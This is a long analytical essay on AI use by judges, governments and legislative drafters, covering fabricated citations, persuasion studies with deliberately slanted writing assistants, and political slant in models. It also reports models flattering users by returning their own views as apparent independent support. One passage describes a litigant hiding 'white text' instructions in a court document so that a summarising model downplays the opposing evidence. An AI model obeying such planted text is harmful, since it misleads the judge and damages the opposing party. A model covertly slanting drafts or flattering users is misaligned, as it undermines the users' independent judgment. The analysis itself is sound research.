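On 30 January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, upheld an order that a health insurer waive fees for an autistic boy's treatment and pay for transport to therapy. The boy's mother had obtained the order from a lower court through a *tutela*, a fast court action that protects fundamental rights. Padilla then added to his ruling four questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers in full.

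Padilla asked ChatGPT whether an autistic minor is exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant a tutela in such cases, whether the fees are a barrier to health care, and whether the country's Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. ChatGPT broadly agreed each time. Padilla wrote that he was using the tool to save drafting time and had checked its answers.

His check missed that ChatGPT had attributed the exemption to the wrong law. It cited Law 1753 of 2015, a real law that is a national development plan. The exemption comes from other rules, according to the Constitutional Court's judgment reviewing the case, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024).

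Padilla disclosed in the ruling that he had used ChatGPT. The Constitutional Court took up the case after two of its justices and the national ombudsman pressed for a review. In August 2024 the court held that the ruling was valid because Padilla had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot.

The court relied on the order of the ruling's text and on Padilla's own testimony. Neither is conclusive, since a judge can consult a chatbot before deciding and still describe the consultation at the end of the ruling. But there is better evidence that ChatGPT didn't change the result. The lower court had reached the same conclusion without it, and Padilla also relied on a 2016 case in which the Constitutional Court had waived fees and ordered transport for another autistic boy. The court widened the transport order only because the original covered trips to therapy but not other medical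 appointments.

In March 2024, staff of the Corte Constitucional justice in charge of the case also repeated Padilla's questions to ChatGPT. When they entered the first question word for word, it no longer said yes, but answered that exemptions vary from country to country. When they told it that a Colombian judge was asking, it discussed Colombian law and said that the exemption might depend on the type of disability and the family's finances.

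A chatbot's answers are partly random, so a few runs can't separate the effects of the date, the context and chance. The runs do show that Padilla could easily have received a less helpful answer, and that copying the questions and answers into a ruling reveals only part of how a judge used the tool. Partly for this reason, the court found that Padilla had fallen short on transparency and responsibility.

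It also objected to the questions, arguing that a judge may ask a general chatbot for descriptive information, such as what autism is or where to look for case law, but may not ask it how to resolve a case. Padilla's second question, on whether to grant a tutela, was very close to asking ChatGPT for the verdict.

### Asking a model what a word means

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, used ChatGPT for a narrower purpose, to help interpret the word "landscaping" in an insurance policy. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurer refused to cover a claim over a child's injury on it. Snell's policy covered landscaping but did not define the word. In his separate opinion, Eleventh Circuit (2024), Newsom explains that dictionaries did not settle its meaning, because some definitions stressed plants while others covered almost any visible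 change to a piece of land.

One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its definition covered practical as well as decorative changes, and included paths and fences. They next asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was that it can be, and Google's Bard gave a broadly similar answer.

The chatbots' answers favoured Snell but had no effect on the outcome. The court decided the case against him on the basis of his insurance application, in which he had denied doing any work on playground equipment. The public knows about the answers only because Newsom chose to write an opinion proposing that judges consider such tools.

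A language model can influence the law much more when a judge asks it for a definition than when a judge asks it for better prose. In an insurance dispute over a child's trampoline injury, for example, a judge who has already decided that a trampoline is not landscaping might have a model tidy up the paragraph that says so. The insurer would win with either version. If the judge first asks the model what "landscaping" means, the answer may decide whether the insurer pays. The definition can also affect people outside the case, because later courts may have to follow it.

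Newsom's second experiment came in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), an Eleventh Circuit case in which a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier for about a minute without touching him. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a harsher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. In 1994 the same court had read this phrase broadly, holding that robbers restrain their victims if they leave them no alternative but to comply. All three judges in 2024 thought this line of cases was wrong, but precedent bound them to uphold the sentence. If a judge adopted a paraphrase like this from a model, it could still be lengthening prison terms thirty years later.

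Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". He used the models partly because ordinary dictionaries don't define the whole phrase (The Decoder, *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*). He found that the answers varied slightly but shared a common core, and he compared the variation to what a survey of millions of Americans would show (AEI, *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*).

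Asking one model a question ten times is more like asking one well-read person ten times than like surveying ten people. Agreement between three models is better evidence, but they were probably trained on much of the same text, which may represent lawyers and journalists better than people who seldom write. A judge could test the method by asking a few hundred members of the public the same question and comparing the answers.

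The wording of the question matters too. Newsom thought it might have been a mistake to ask directly about the trampoline. ChatGPT might also have said yes if the clerk had asked whether the same work was "construction", which would have supported the opposite conclusion. A model asked for a definition before anyone mentions the disputed facts is less likely to give the answer the person asking hopes for.

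Another difficulty is that models change. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) notes that ChatGPT 5.5 had replaced ChatGPT 3.5 by June 2026. An insurance policy signed in 2023 should not change meaning when a company updates its chatbot. A lawyer who wants to challenge a model's definition on appeal may also find that the company has retired the model, whereas an old dictionary would still be available in a library.

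The chatbots' reading of "landscaping" would have helped a policyholder, and a narrow reading of "physically restrained" helps a defendant, but two terms are far too few to show whether chatbots' answers tend to favour one side. If a model tended to interpret insurance policies broadly and many judges used it, insurers would lose more cases, even if no single opinion contained an error.

### Two rulings that US judges withdrew

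In the summer of 2025, two US district judges issued rulings that contained invented material. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, released a decision in a securities lawsuit on 30 June. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, and the decision quoted passages that don't exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July that a law clerk had drafted with Perplexity, an AI search tool.

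The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the kinds of error in the two orders: misquotations of state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and invented quotes attributed to defendants.

The ABA Journal article *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions* reports that both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out errors. Press reports raised the possibility of AI use, and in October Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the judges to ask about it. Later that month, three to four months after the rulings, both judges confirmed by letter that their staff had used AI.

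Wingate's order had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. He replaced it with a corrected version that also blocked the law, so Perplexity's errors do not seem to have changed the result. Neals withdrew his decision, which contained invented quotations, so it did not resolve any part of the parties' dispute.

Wingate told the Senate that the clerk had used Perplexity strictly as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the court file. Even a summary of the file can influence a ruling if the judge relies on it to learn what the parties argued. Litigants would also have found an omission from such a summary much harder to prove than an invented quotation.

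Wingate's drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check. According to TribLive, neither ruling had been through its chambers' usual process. Neals called the release of his decision a "human error". The two cases suggest that busy offices sometimes skip careful review, but they are weak evidence of how well it works.

Neals's ban on using generative AI for research and drafting did not prevent the mistake either. The policy was only verbal, and the intern broke it without telling anyone. FedScoop reports that he has since put it in writing. A written rule makes it harder for staff to claim they didn't know about it, but someone still has to check the citations to find out whether they follow it.

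### What courts allow judges to do

Court systems have since written rules for judges and their staff. Some limit what a judge may ask a model to do, and others cover what the judge must tell the parties.

| Rules | Use of a model | Disclosure to the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, Constitutional Court, August 2024 | Descriptive information that the judge verifies, but not how to resolve a case | Required |
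| England and Wales, October 2025 | Summaries and administrative work. Legal research and analysis are not recommended | Not generally required |
| US federal courts, interim guidance, July 2025 | Allowed, with a warning against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases | Judges should consider it |

Colombia has the most demanding disclosure rule. A judge who uses a language model must tell the parties, explain how the model works and why it was needed, and set out what part its output plays in the decision. The Corte Constitucional also ordered the council that administers the courts to issue guidance within four months. The rule is strict partly because the use of such tools had come to light only when judges declared it, so the court suspected there were more cases than were known.

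The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name and requires them to read the underlying documents themselves. Judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and the guidance makes no exception for AI. The October 2025 version replaced one from April and was still current in August 2026.

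It is reasonable to argue that judges need not disclose their use of language models, because a judgment includes its reasons and a party can appeal if they are bad, whoever or whatever suggested them. But this argument works better for errors than for choices of interpretation. A barrister can find a misquoted statute without knowing that the judge used a chatbot. If a model supplied one of two defensible meanings of a word, the judgment may look sound, and only disclosure would prompt anyone to ask whether the judge had considered the other.

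The English guidance warns judges that chatbots' answers about the law often draw heavily on American and historic material. Two civil society groups raised a similar concern in the Colombian case, arguing that a model might favour North American or European case law simply because more of it is online. A judge in Bogotá who asks what makes a hearing fair could receive an accurate account of US practice, and checking for false citations would not reveal the problem.

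Judges also have to watch for bias that the parties introduce. The guidance describes "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. A litigant could use it to hide an instruction in a document, telling any model that summarises the document to play down the other side's evidence. A judge might not detect the resulting bias even by reading the original document.

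In April 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, described how English judges use AI to help anonymise judgments, especially in family cases. The judge first writes the judgment, and the tool then suggests changes to hide people's identities, which the judge can accept or reject, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). The tool could make the serious mistake of missing a detail that identifies a child, but there is little scope for it to affect who wins.

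The US federal judiciary's rules on AI are still provisional. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts, which supports the federal courts, described the judiciary's approach to Grassley when it forwarded the two judges' letters. The interim guidance, from July 2025, asks users to verify what a model produces and encourages individual courts to set their own policies. A lawyer who appears before several federal judges may therefore face different rules, such as Neals's ban.

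### Policy papers with invented sources

A minister or board may rely on a policy paper when deciding which rules to make, even though the paper is not binding. In 2024 and 2025, several governments published papers with fabricated citations.

Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI for the citations in a draft resolution on restricting mobile phones in schools. The Alaska Beacon, a local news site, reported in October 2024 that four of the six citations referred to journal articles that don't exist. Bishop said she had noticed the problem and sent the state education board corrected citations before its vote. But the version she said the board adopted still contained some of the mistakes.

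The White House published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of the sources it cited did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper listed under her name. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected report without confirming that anyone had used AI. The Washington Post found stronger evidence of AI use in some of the report's web links, which contained a marker that OpenAI's tools leave in references.

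The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year education plan in August 2025. About two weeks later, the public broadcaster CBC reported that the plan contained at least 15 citations to sources that don't exist. One cited a film that appears in a university's citation guide as a made-up example. The education department acknowledged possible errors in the citations. The evidence of AI use is the fake citations themselves, since people seldom invent that many sources by accident.

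Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, and published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version published in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also agreed to refund part of its fee.

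| Paper | Who exposed the fault | When | Was AI use admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, school phones | Reporters, though Bishop said she had already noticed it | After the board's vote | Yes |
| White House, children's health | Reporters | One week after publication | No, but traces in the links suggest it |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, education | Reporters | About two weeks after publication | No, people inferred it from the errors |
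| Australia, welfare penalties | An academic | The month after publication | Yes, in the corrected version |

Deloitte's disclosure confirms that its staff used a model but does not prove that the model produced every false reference. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the errors are the only public evidence that a model was used. A language model is the most likely source of the 15 false citations there, because someone could have copied a few from another careless document but probably not that many.

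### What these discoveries show about review

Official review failed to keep false references out of any of these papers, including one that someone had supposedly corrected. The mistakes were very easy to check. A reader who suspects that an article is invented can search for its title and look in the journal, without any expertise in education or medicine.

The four papers show that a government's approval of a document doesn't mean anyone opened its sources. It isn't clear how many people tried to check them. An official who reviews a long report may concentrate on its recommendations and assume that the authors checked the footnotes, and the authors may expect the department to do it. The later research on automation bias is a better guide to how people behave when they do examine a model's work.

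Outsiders found the faults quickly because they had a reason to look. Keyes knew which papers she had written, and the litigants in the two US court cases stood to gain by finding a mistake. Most policy papers have no opposing party who checks every page, and a report on drainage standards may have no journalists reading it either. These prominent cases therefore probably make detection look faster than it usually is.

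The false citations may also have had little effect on the policies. Australia's employment department said that the corrections did not change the substance of Deloitte's review or its recommendations. The recommendations may have rested on other, sound evidence, or Deloitte may have reached its conclusions first and looked for references afterwards, much as Padilla said he did with ChatGPT's answers. If Deloitte did the latter, checking the citations would correct the footnotes without testing whether the policy was sound.

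The cases don't show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many official papers contain a model's text, how many false references staff removed before publication, or how many remain unnoticed. Besides the four papers that failed review, there could be hundreds that passed it properly or hundreds that nobody has checked.

Citation checks reveal even less about slanted choices. If a model drafting Alaska's phone policy had extended the ban from lessons to the whole school day without being asked, every study in the footnotes could still have been real. A reporter who looked them all up would have found nothing wrong, and the longer ban would have looked like an ordinary policy choice.

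Reviewers who missed invented articles might still notice this. Parents and teachers care more about the hours of a phone ban than about its footnotes, and someone might well object to the longer ban. They would be less likely to question a default that affects few people or looks like a technicality. If they did object, they would argue about whether the rule was sensible, and the draft would contain no obvious sign that a model had chosen it.

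## How a first draft shapes what a law aims at

Whoever writes the first version of a law often decides things that later readers treat as technical details. Drafting influence is the effect of that first version on the final text. It matters most in the clauses that set out who gets a licence, who has to prove what, and what happens if an agency does nothing. These clauses can pass from person to person whether a lawyer, a lobbyist or a language model drafted them.

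### The clauses that carry an aim

Suppose a city wants to license businesses that store lithium batteries, which can catch fire. The table shows choices a drafter might make in each part of the law.

| Part of the text | A possible choice | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "battery store" is a site used mainly for storing batteries | A supermarket with a storeroom full of them needs no licence |
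| Default | Licences renew automatically unless the fire department objects | A site keeps its licence if nobody looks at it |
| Burden of proof | The applicant must show that the site is safe | Doubtful applications fail |
| Threshold | The law covers sites with more than 10 tonnes | An owner with 18 tonnes can avoid it by using two sites |
| Deadline | An application succeeds if the department doesn't answer in 90 days | A short-staffed department licenses sites it has never examined |
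| Exemption | Sites that opened before 2020 need no licence | Established firms avoid a cost that their new competitors have to pay |
| Enforcement | The maximum fine is $500 | A large firm may find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply |
| Omission | The law doesn't mention inspections after the first year | Owners can let safety lapse later |

These choices take up little space in a bill, as Kolodin's definition of a deepfake did. Lauterbach (2021) points out in *Measuring Effective Lawmaking* that two bills with the same word count can use different policy tools.

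Omissions are probably the hardest problems to notice in a first draft. A reader can see a 10-tonne threshold and object to it, but will only notice that the law doesn't provide for later inspections if they think of inspections themselves.

### One licensing scheme, two drafts

Suppose 1,000 businesses apply for a battery licence. Of these, 500 clearly meet the safety standard and 200 clearly fail it. The other 300 use a new storage design with no fire record, so nobody can prove it safe or unsafe.

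Under one draft, the fire department must grant a licence unless it can show a risk, while under the other it must refuse a licence unless the applicant can show that the site is safe.

| Draft | 500 clearly safe | 200 clearly unsafe | 300 unproven | Total licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant unless the department shows a risk | Licence | No licence | Licence | 800 |
| Refuse unless the applicant shows safety | Licence | No licence | No licence | 500 |

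Both drafts could open with the same purpose clause, such as "to protect residents from fire while supporting the city's battery businesses". The "grant unless" draft produces 60 percent more licences, but a reviewer who tests both drafts on a clearly safe site and a clearly dangerous one would find no difference, because they treat the 700 clear cases identically.

Neither draft contains an error. If 30 of the 300 unproven sites are dangerous, "grant unless" licenses those 30, while "refuse unless" turns away 270 safe businesses. Elected politicians should decide which is worse, because the answer depends on how bad the fires would be and how much the businesses matter to the city. DOGE's instructions for SweetREX similarly put the burden of proof on staff who wanted to keep a regulation, by requiring them to explain why.

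One clause can also weaken another, so a council that debated only the burden of proof could wrongly think it had passed a strict law. Suppose the city chooses "refuse unless" but adds the 90-day deadline from the first table, and the department has time to examine only 600 applications, picked at random. It would approve about 300 of those, and the other 400 would succeed automatically at the deadline. Of the 700 licences granted, about 80 would go to sites that clearly fail the standard.

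### Experiments with a slanted writing assistant

Whether a drafter would notice and change such a choice in a model's text depends partly on psychology. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested something similar in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asking 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word.

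The researchers had added a hidden instruction to every request. For about half of the assisted writers, it told the model to explain why social media is good, and for the rest, why it is bad. An agency could slant its own drafting tool the same way through the system prompt.

A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole, so accepting everything to finish quickly doesn't fully explain the effect. Haste made the effect larger, but it also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

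The assistant also changed what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. This effect was about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for the effect on the text. The effect on the text matters more for legislation, because a statute binds people regardless of what its drafter believes.

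Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with the slant said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. A drafter is therefore probably least likely to notice a slanted clause when they agree with it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including several of the 2023 team, published two more experiments in 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools. Participants whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of assisted writers who accepted none of the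 suggested words. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect than the assistant.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand so they could see how far each person's views shifted. They warned some participants in advance that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American for its article *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

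Studies of chatbots that talk to people, rather than help them write, give mixed results on whether recognising a model's bias reduces its influence. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model before making political decisions. Recognising the bias did not protect them, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT openly tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was biased. People may find it easier to discount an opponent's argument than a phrase that a model adds to their own sentence.

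A warning might also work better in drafting than these results suggest. The failed warnings were meant to stop people's attitudes from shifting. A lawyer who knows that a tool favours applicants can check the burden of proof and change it, even if the tool has made her a little more sympathetic to them.

### How writers take over a suggested idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at how this influence works. They had 19 people do the social media task with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying a recording of what they had typed. They also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions.

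Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say. People then stopped thinking about the question and started deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion. If it was roughly right, they usually took it and edited it to sound more like themselves. One participant accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" and deleted only the word "overall", being unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. A legislator might likewise change the 90-day clause to 60 days but keep the rule that silence means approval.

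Most of these writers felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. One said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant.

In the logs, the odds that a topic appeared in someone's essay were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested it at least once. That figure probably overstates the assistant's influence, because the model continues what a person has already written, so someone who starts writing about addiction will get more suggestions about it. Comparing the two assistants gives better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who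 wrote alone.

This narrowing could be a problem if it also happens in legislative drafting. A drafter who starts with a model's eight polished clauses for a battery law may improve all eight and never think of adding one on inspections. With a blank page, the drafter would have to ask what the law needs and might think of inspections.

### From short essays to statutes

The effects are probably smaller among professional drafters. Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and nobody would hold them to what they wrote. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, cautions that paid online participants may care less than ordinary users whether a suggestion matches what they mean, which could exaggerate the influence of suggestions. Legislative counsel have training, more time, colleagues who read their work and a set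 of instructions to compare it with. Their job is also to express somebody else's policy, so a change in their own opinion may not affect the text.

The researchers also deliberately made their assistants one-sided. Bhat and colleagues caution that their strongest conclusions apply only to such assistants. An ordinary model may favor one side less strongly or less consistently on the questions a drafter asks.

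Other differences could make the effect larger. The assistants in these experiments offered a phrase or a couple of sentences at a time, while a legislator can ask a chatbot for a whole bill. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed. Most people also have some view of social media before they start writing, but a drafter may have no view on whether a licence should last three years or five. An official who has to finish a draft rule in 30 days, as the Department of Transportation's general counsel wants, may be more like the hurried participants than the careful ones.

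The experiments make it plausible that people will keep a model's framing without noticing, but they can't show how often this happens in a ministry, because the participants were members of the public recruited online. The three writing studies also share several authors and use similar tools, so they are not fully independent.

Researchers could directly test whether a first draft shapes a law's policy by giving 90 legislative lawyers the same vague instruction to license battery stores. Thirty would start from the "grant unless" draft, 30 from the "refuse unless" draft and 30 from a blank page, and all would write a finished bill. If most lawyers in the first two groups kept the burden of proof in the draft they received, the draft would have determined the policy. The blank-page group would show what lawyers choose without a draft.

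### Bills that interest groups write

Legislators were using other people's drafts long before chatbots. Companies, campaign groups and think tanks write "model bills" and offer them to legislators in many states. In 2019, after a two-year investigation, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and that more than 2,100 of them had become law.

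Those two figures come from the newspapers. In a separate analysis, the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases and traced the wording in dozens of them.

The newspapers collected more than 2,100 model bills and used a computer program to compare them with nearly a million bills, mostly from between 2010 and October 2018. The program scored each match out of 100 based on shared strings of words, and the newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or more. The Center for Public Integrity's account of the method describes these bills as duplicating "substantial amounts of text", so "almost entirely" may be too strong for some of them. But the newspapers estimated that another 10,000 bills with lower scores were probably copies too, and many groups keep their models private, so the true number is probably higher than 10,000.

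It's less clear how much of the copied text remained in the final laws, because the program compared model bills with the bills legislators introduced, and committees may have rewritten some of the 2,100 before they passed. The count also doesn't show that copied bills pass more often than others.

A bill's title can hide its aim, as the Asbestos Transparency Act shows. This model bill came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an industry-supported group that brings conservative legislators and companies together. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 enacted it. The bill required people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, to claim money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company, but it did not require companies to reveal which products contained asbestos. Claiming from a trust can take months, and many patients die within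 a year of diagnosis. Their families can still sue, but for far less money.

A lawyer who promoted the bill told Colorado legislators that it only changed the timing of the trust claim. That was close to literally true, but the timing could determine how much money these patients got. One legislator called the bill "a gift to defendants", and Colorado rejected it twice, which shows that an unfriendly reader can discover the aim of an outside draft.

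Many sponsors did not know where their bills came from. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 bills copied from model legislation and said he was stunned to learn it. Members there seek co-sponsors with a short memo that need not include the bill's text or name its author. When USA Today interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, half said they had known the source. Another 20 said they didn't know it or claimed to have written at least part of the bill.

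Professional drafters don't necessarily remove this text. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office said that the office frequently copies from model legislation and that the legislator decides whether to use the result. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the drafting staff a think tank's bill and asked that it be "drafted as stated".

Copying is not always a sign of hidden influence. The largest source of copied bills was the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that advises states. Its model legislation led to more than 4,300 bills, compared with nearly 2,900 for ALEC's, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

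### Who accepts an outside draft

Legislators without enough time or staff seem to accept outside drafts most readily. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, finds that they rely more on ALEC's bills, especially if they already sympathise with business. In 1995, states that spent less on their legislatures, and those whose legislators spent less time on policy, were much more likely to enact ALEC bills, according to an LSE summary of this research (2014). Other differences between the states could explain some of this, a limitation noted in the summary.

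Hertel-Fernandez told USA Today that new legislators may know they are conservative and pro-business, but not what that means for a particular bill. ALEC tells them. Something very similar happened in Porto Alegre, where Rosário knew what he wanted for people whose water meters had been stolen, and ChatGPT added a deadline, a penalty and an exception.

Unlike a chatbot, ALEC also invites legislators to conferences, introduces them to donors and keeps in touch with them for years. Hertel-Fernandez thinks these relationships matter as much as the bills, so the number of enacted model bills can't show how persuasive a draft is by itself. Legislators may also pick a model bill because they already share its aim, in which case the text didn't change their minds.

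A lobby group has a known interest, so a legislator who learns that insurers wrote an asbestos bill knows to look for clauses that save insurers money. With a chatbot's draft, the legislator has no obvious place to start looking, because the model may have no consistent aim, or may lean one way on licences and another on taxes.

Researchers can also trace a model bill by its wording, because many legislatures receive the same text. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compares nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobby with state bills from 1995 to 2013. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) uses shared wording to measure how similar two bills' policies are. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) has searched bills about AI for language from two model bills, one from the software company Workday and one from a civil rights group.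 A chatbot can phrase the same exemption differently for each user, so these methods would often miss it.

They can also miss a change of aim when the wording is nearly the same. The two battery drafts might share 99 percent of their text and score as near-copies, even though one leads to 300 more licences. The ACLU notes that legislators who copy bills make "small but sometimes significant tweaks".

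### Whether bargaining overrides the draft

Some people would say this exaggerates the importance of drafting, because politicians settle a law's aims when they give instructions, bargain and vote on amendments, and the drafter only records the result. There is good evidence that a first draft can be entirely replaced. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, was seven pages long when introduced and concerned mortgage help for people in the armed forces, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. The final law was about 900 pages long. More generally, Wilkerson (2017) says in *Beyond Bills and Floor Votes* that a law can be completely different from what its sponsor proposed.

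Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, point out that the few bills that pass Congress often carry language from other bills. A provision can therefore outlast the bill it first appeared in, so it still matters who drafted it.

In the case of the battery law, the objection works if the mayor's instruction is to refuse every applicant who can't prove that a site is safe, because she has then settled the 300 unproven cases herself. If a model writes "grant unless" anyway, anyone can find the error by comparing the draft with her instruction. But if she asks only for a scheme that is fair to business and keeps people safe, both drafts follow her instruction, and the drafter decides the 300 cases.

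Bargaining could still correct this. Battery companies and residents near the sites both have a lot at stake, and one side would probably notice the burden of proof and demand a change. But if the council is evenly split, the starting text can decide the outcome. Suppose 45 councillors want "grant unless", 45 want "refuse unless" and 10 abstain. An amendment in either direction would tie 45 to 45 and fail, under the usual rule that a tie defeats a motion. The council would keep whichever version it started with, even though everyone had read and debated the clause.

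Amendments are less likely to help if the people affected by a bill don't know about it. Many people might come to a public meeting about a law on battery stores, but probably not to one about licences to hire out scaffolding. The few firms that had applied with a new type of scaffold might not learn who had the burden of proof until the city refused them.

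## Whether models bring aims of their own to a draft

A drafter who keeps a model's wording also keeps any slant in it. On many contested issues, language models repeatedly take the same side, even when nobody asks them to take one. Researchers have measured this slant mainly in questionnaires, essays and policy advice, and hardly at all in draft statutes or rules.

Nobody has publicly shown that a model's own aim changed an enacted text. In the closest documented case, the Porto Alegre ordinance, ChatGPT's additions did not consistently favour one side.

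### Four sources of a consistent slant

Suppose a city repeatedly asks a model to draft a law licensing battery stores, and most of the drafts require the fire department to prove that a site is dangerous. That slant could come from any of four sources.

| Source | How it could favour applicants | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Most licensing laws online favour applicants | The slant is already there before the developer trains the model to follow instructions |
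| The developer's training choices | The people who rated sample answers preferred drafts that sounded friendly to business | The slant appears or grows during that later training |
| The agency's prompt | The system prompt asks for light burdens on business | The slant disappears without the system prompt |
| The user's own view, returned as flattery | The user complained about red tape | The slant reverses when a user with the opposite view makes the same request |

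If the city has the system prompt, it can run the last two tests itself. The first two require the base model (the model before it is trained to follow instructions), which many developers don't release.

A slant counts as the model's own if it comes from the training text or the developer's choices, and as the officials' if it comes from the agency's prompt. Flattery is harder to classify because the slant comes from the user, who may still mistake the draft for independent support. An official who suspects that licensing is too strict could get a draft that supports this view, and then tell the minister that the tool reached the same conclusion. The effects of flattery should partly cancel out across an office only if its staff disagree with one another.

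*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) provides the best evidence for separating the effects of training text from those of developers' choices. Rozado had base models and ordinary chatbots write thousands of US policy recommendations on subjects such as immigration and Social Security, and another model labelled each one as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The chatbots' recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and so were the base models', though generally to a lesser degree. He also tested two experimental models, one with extra training on left-wing text and one with extra training on right-wing text, and their recommendations mostly followed that training.

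This suggests that training text produces a mild slant, that later training strengthens it, and that a developer could reverse it. The comparison is rough because base models often write incoherently, which makes any slant harder to measure. The model that did the labelling was also a chatbot and may have its own slant. However, a second method, which counts phrases typical of each party's members of Congress, also put every chatbot closer to the Democrats.

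A model can have political leanings that its developer did not intend. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model may write in favour of same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness. The paper also cites research in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left.

### Governments as a source

A government can influence developers' choices through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user prompts those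 judgments or can readily see them. New contracts must include both principles. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke them and didn't fix the problem, the supplier pays for removing the model.

The order's ban on developers covers only judgments they build in intentionally, so it may allow a slant that a model picked up from its training text, although the order also calls for neutral models in general. The order mainly covers what suppliers build into their products, so an agency can probably still add its own slanted prompt, as DOGE did with SweetREX.

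Suppliers can show they are open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents. The order discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A system prompt would reveal an instruction to favour one side, but not a slant the model picked up in training.

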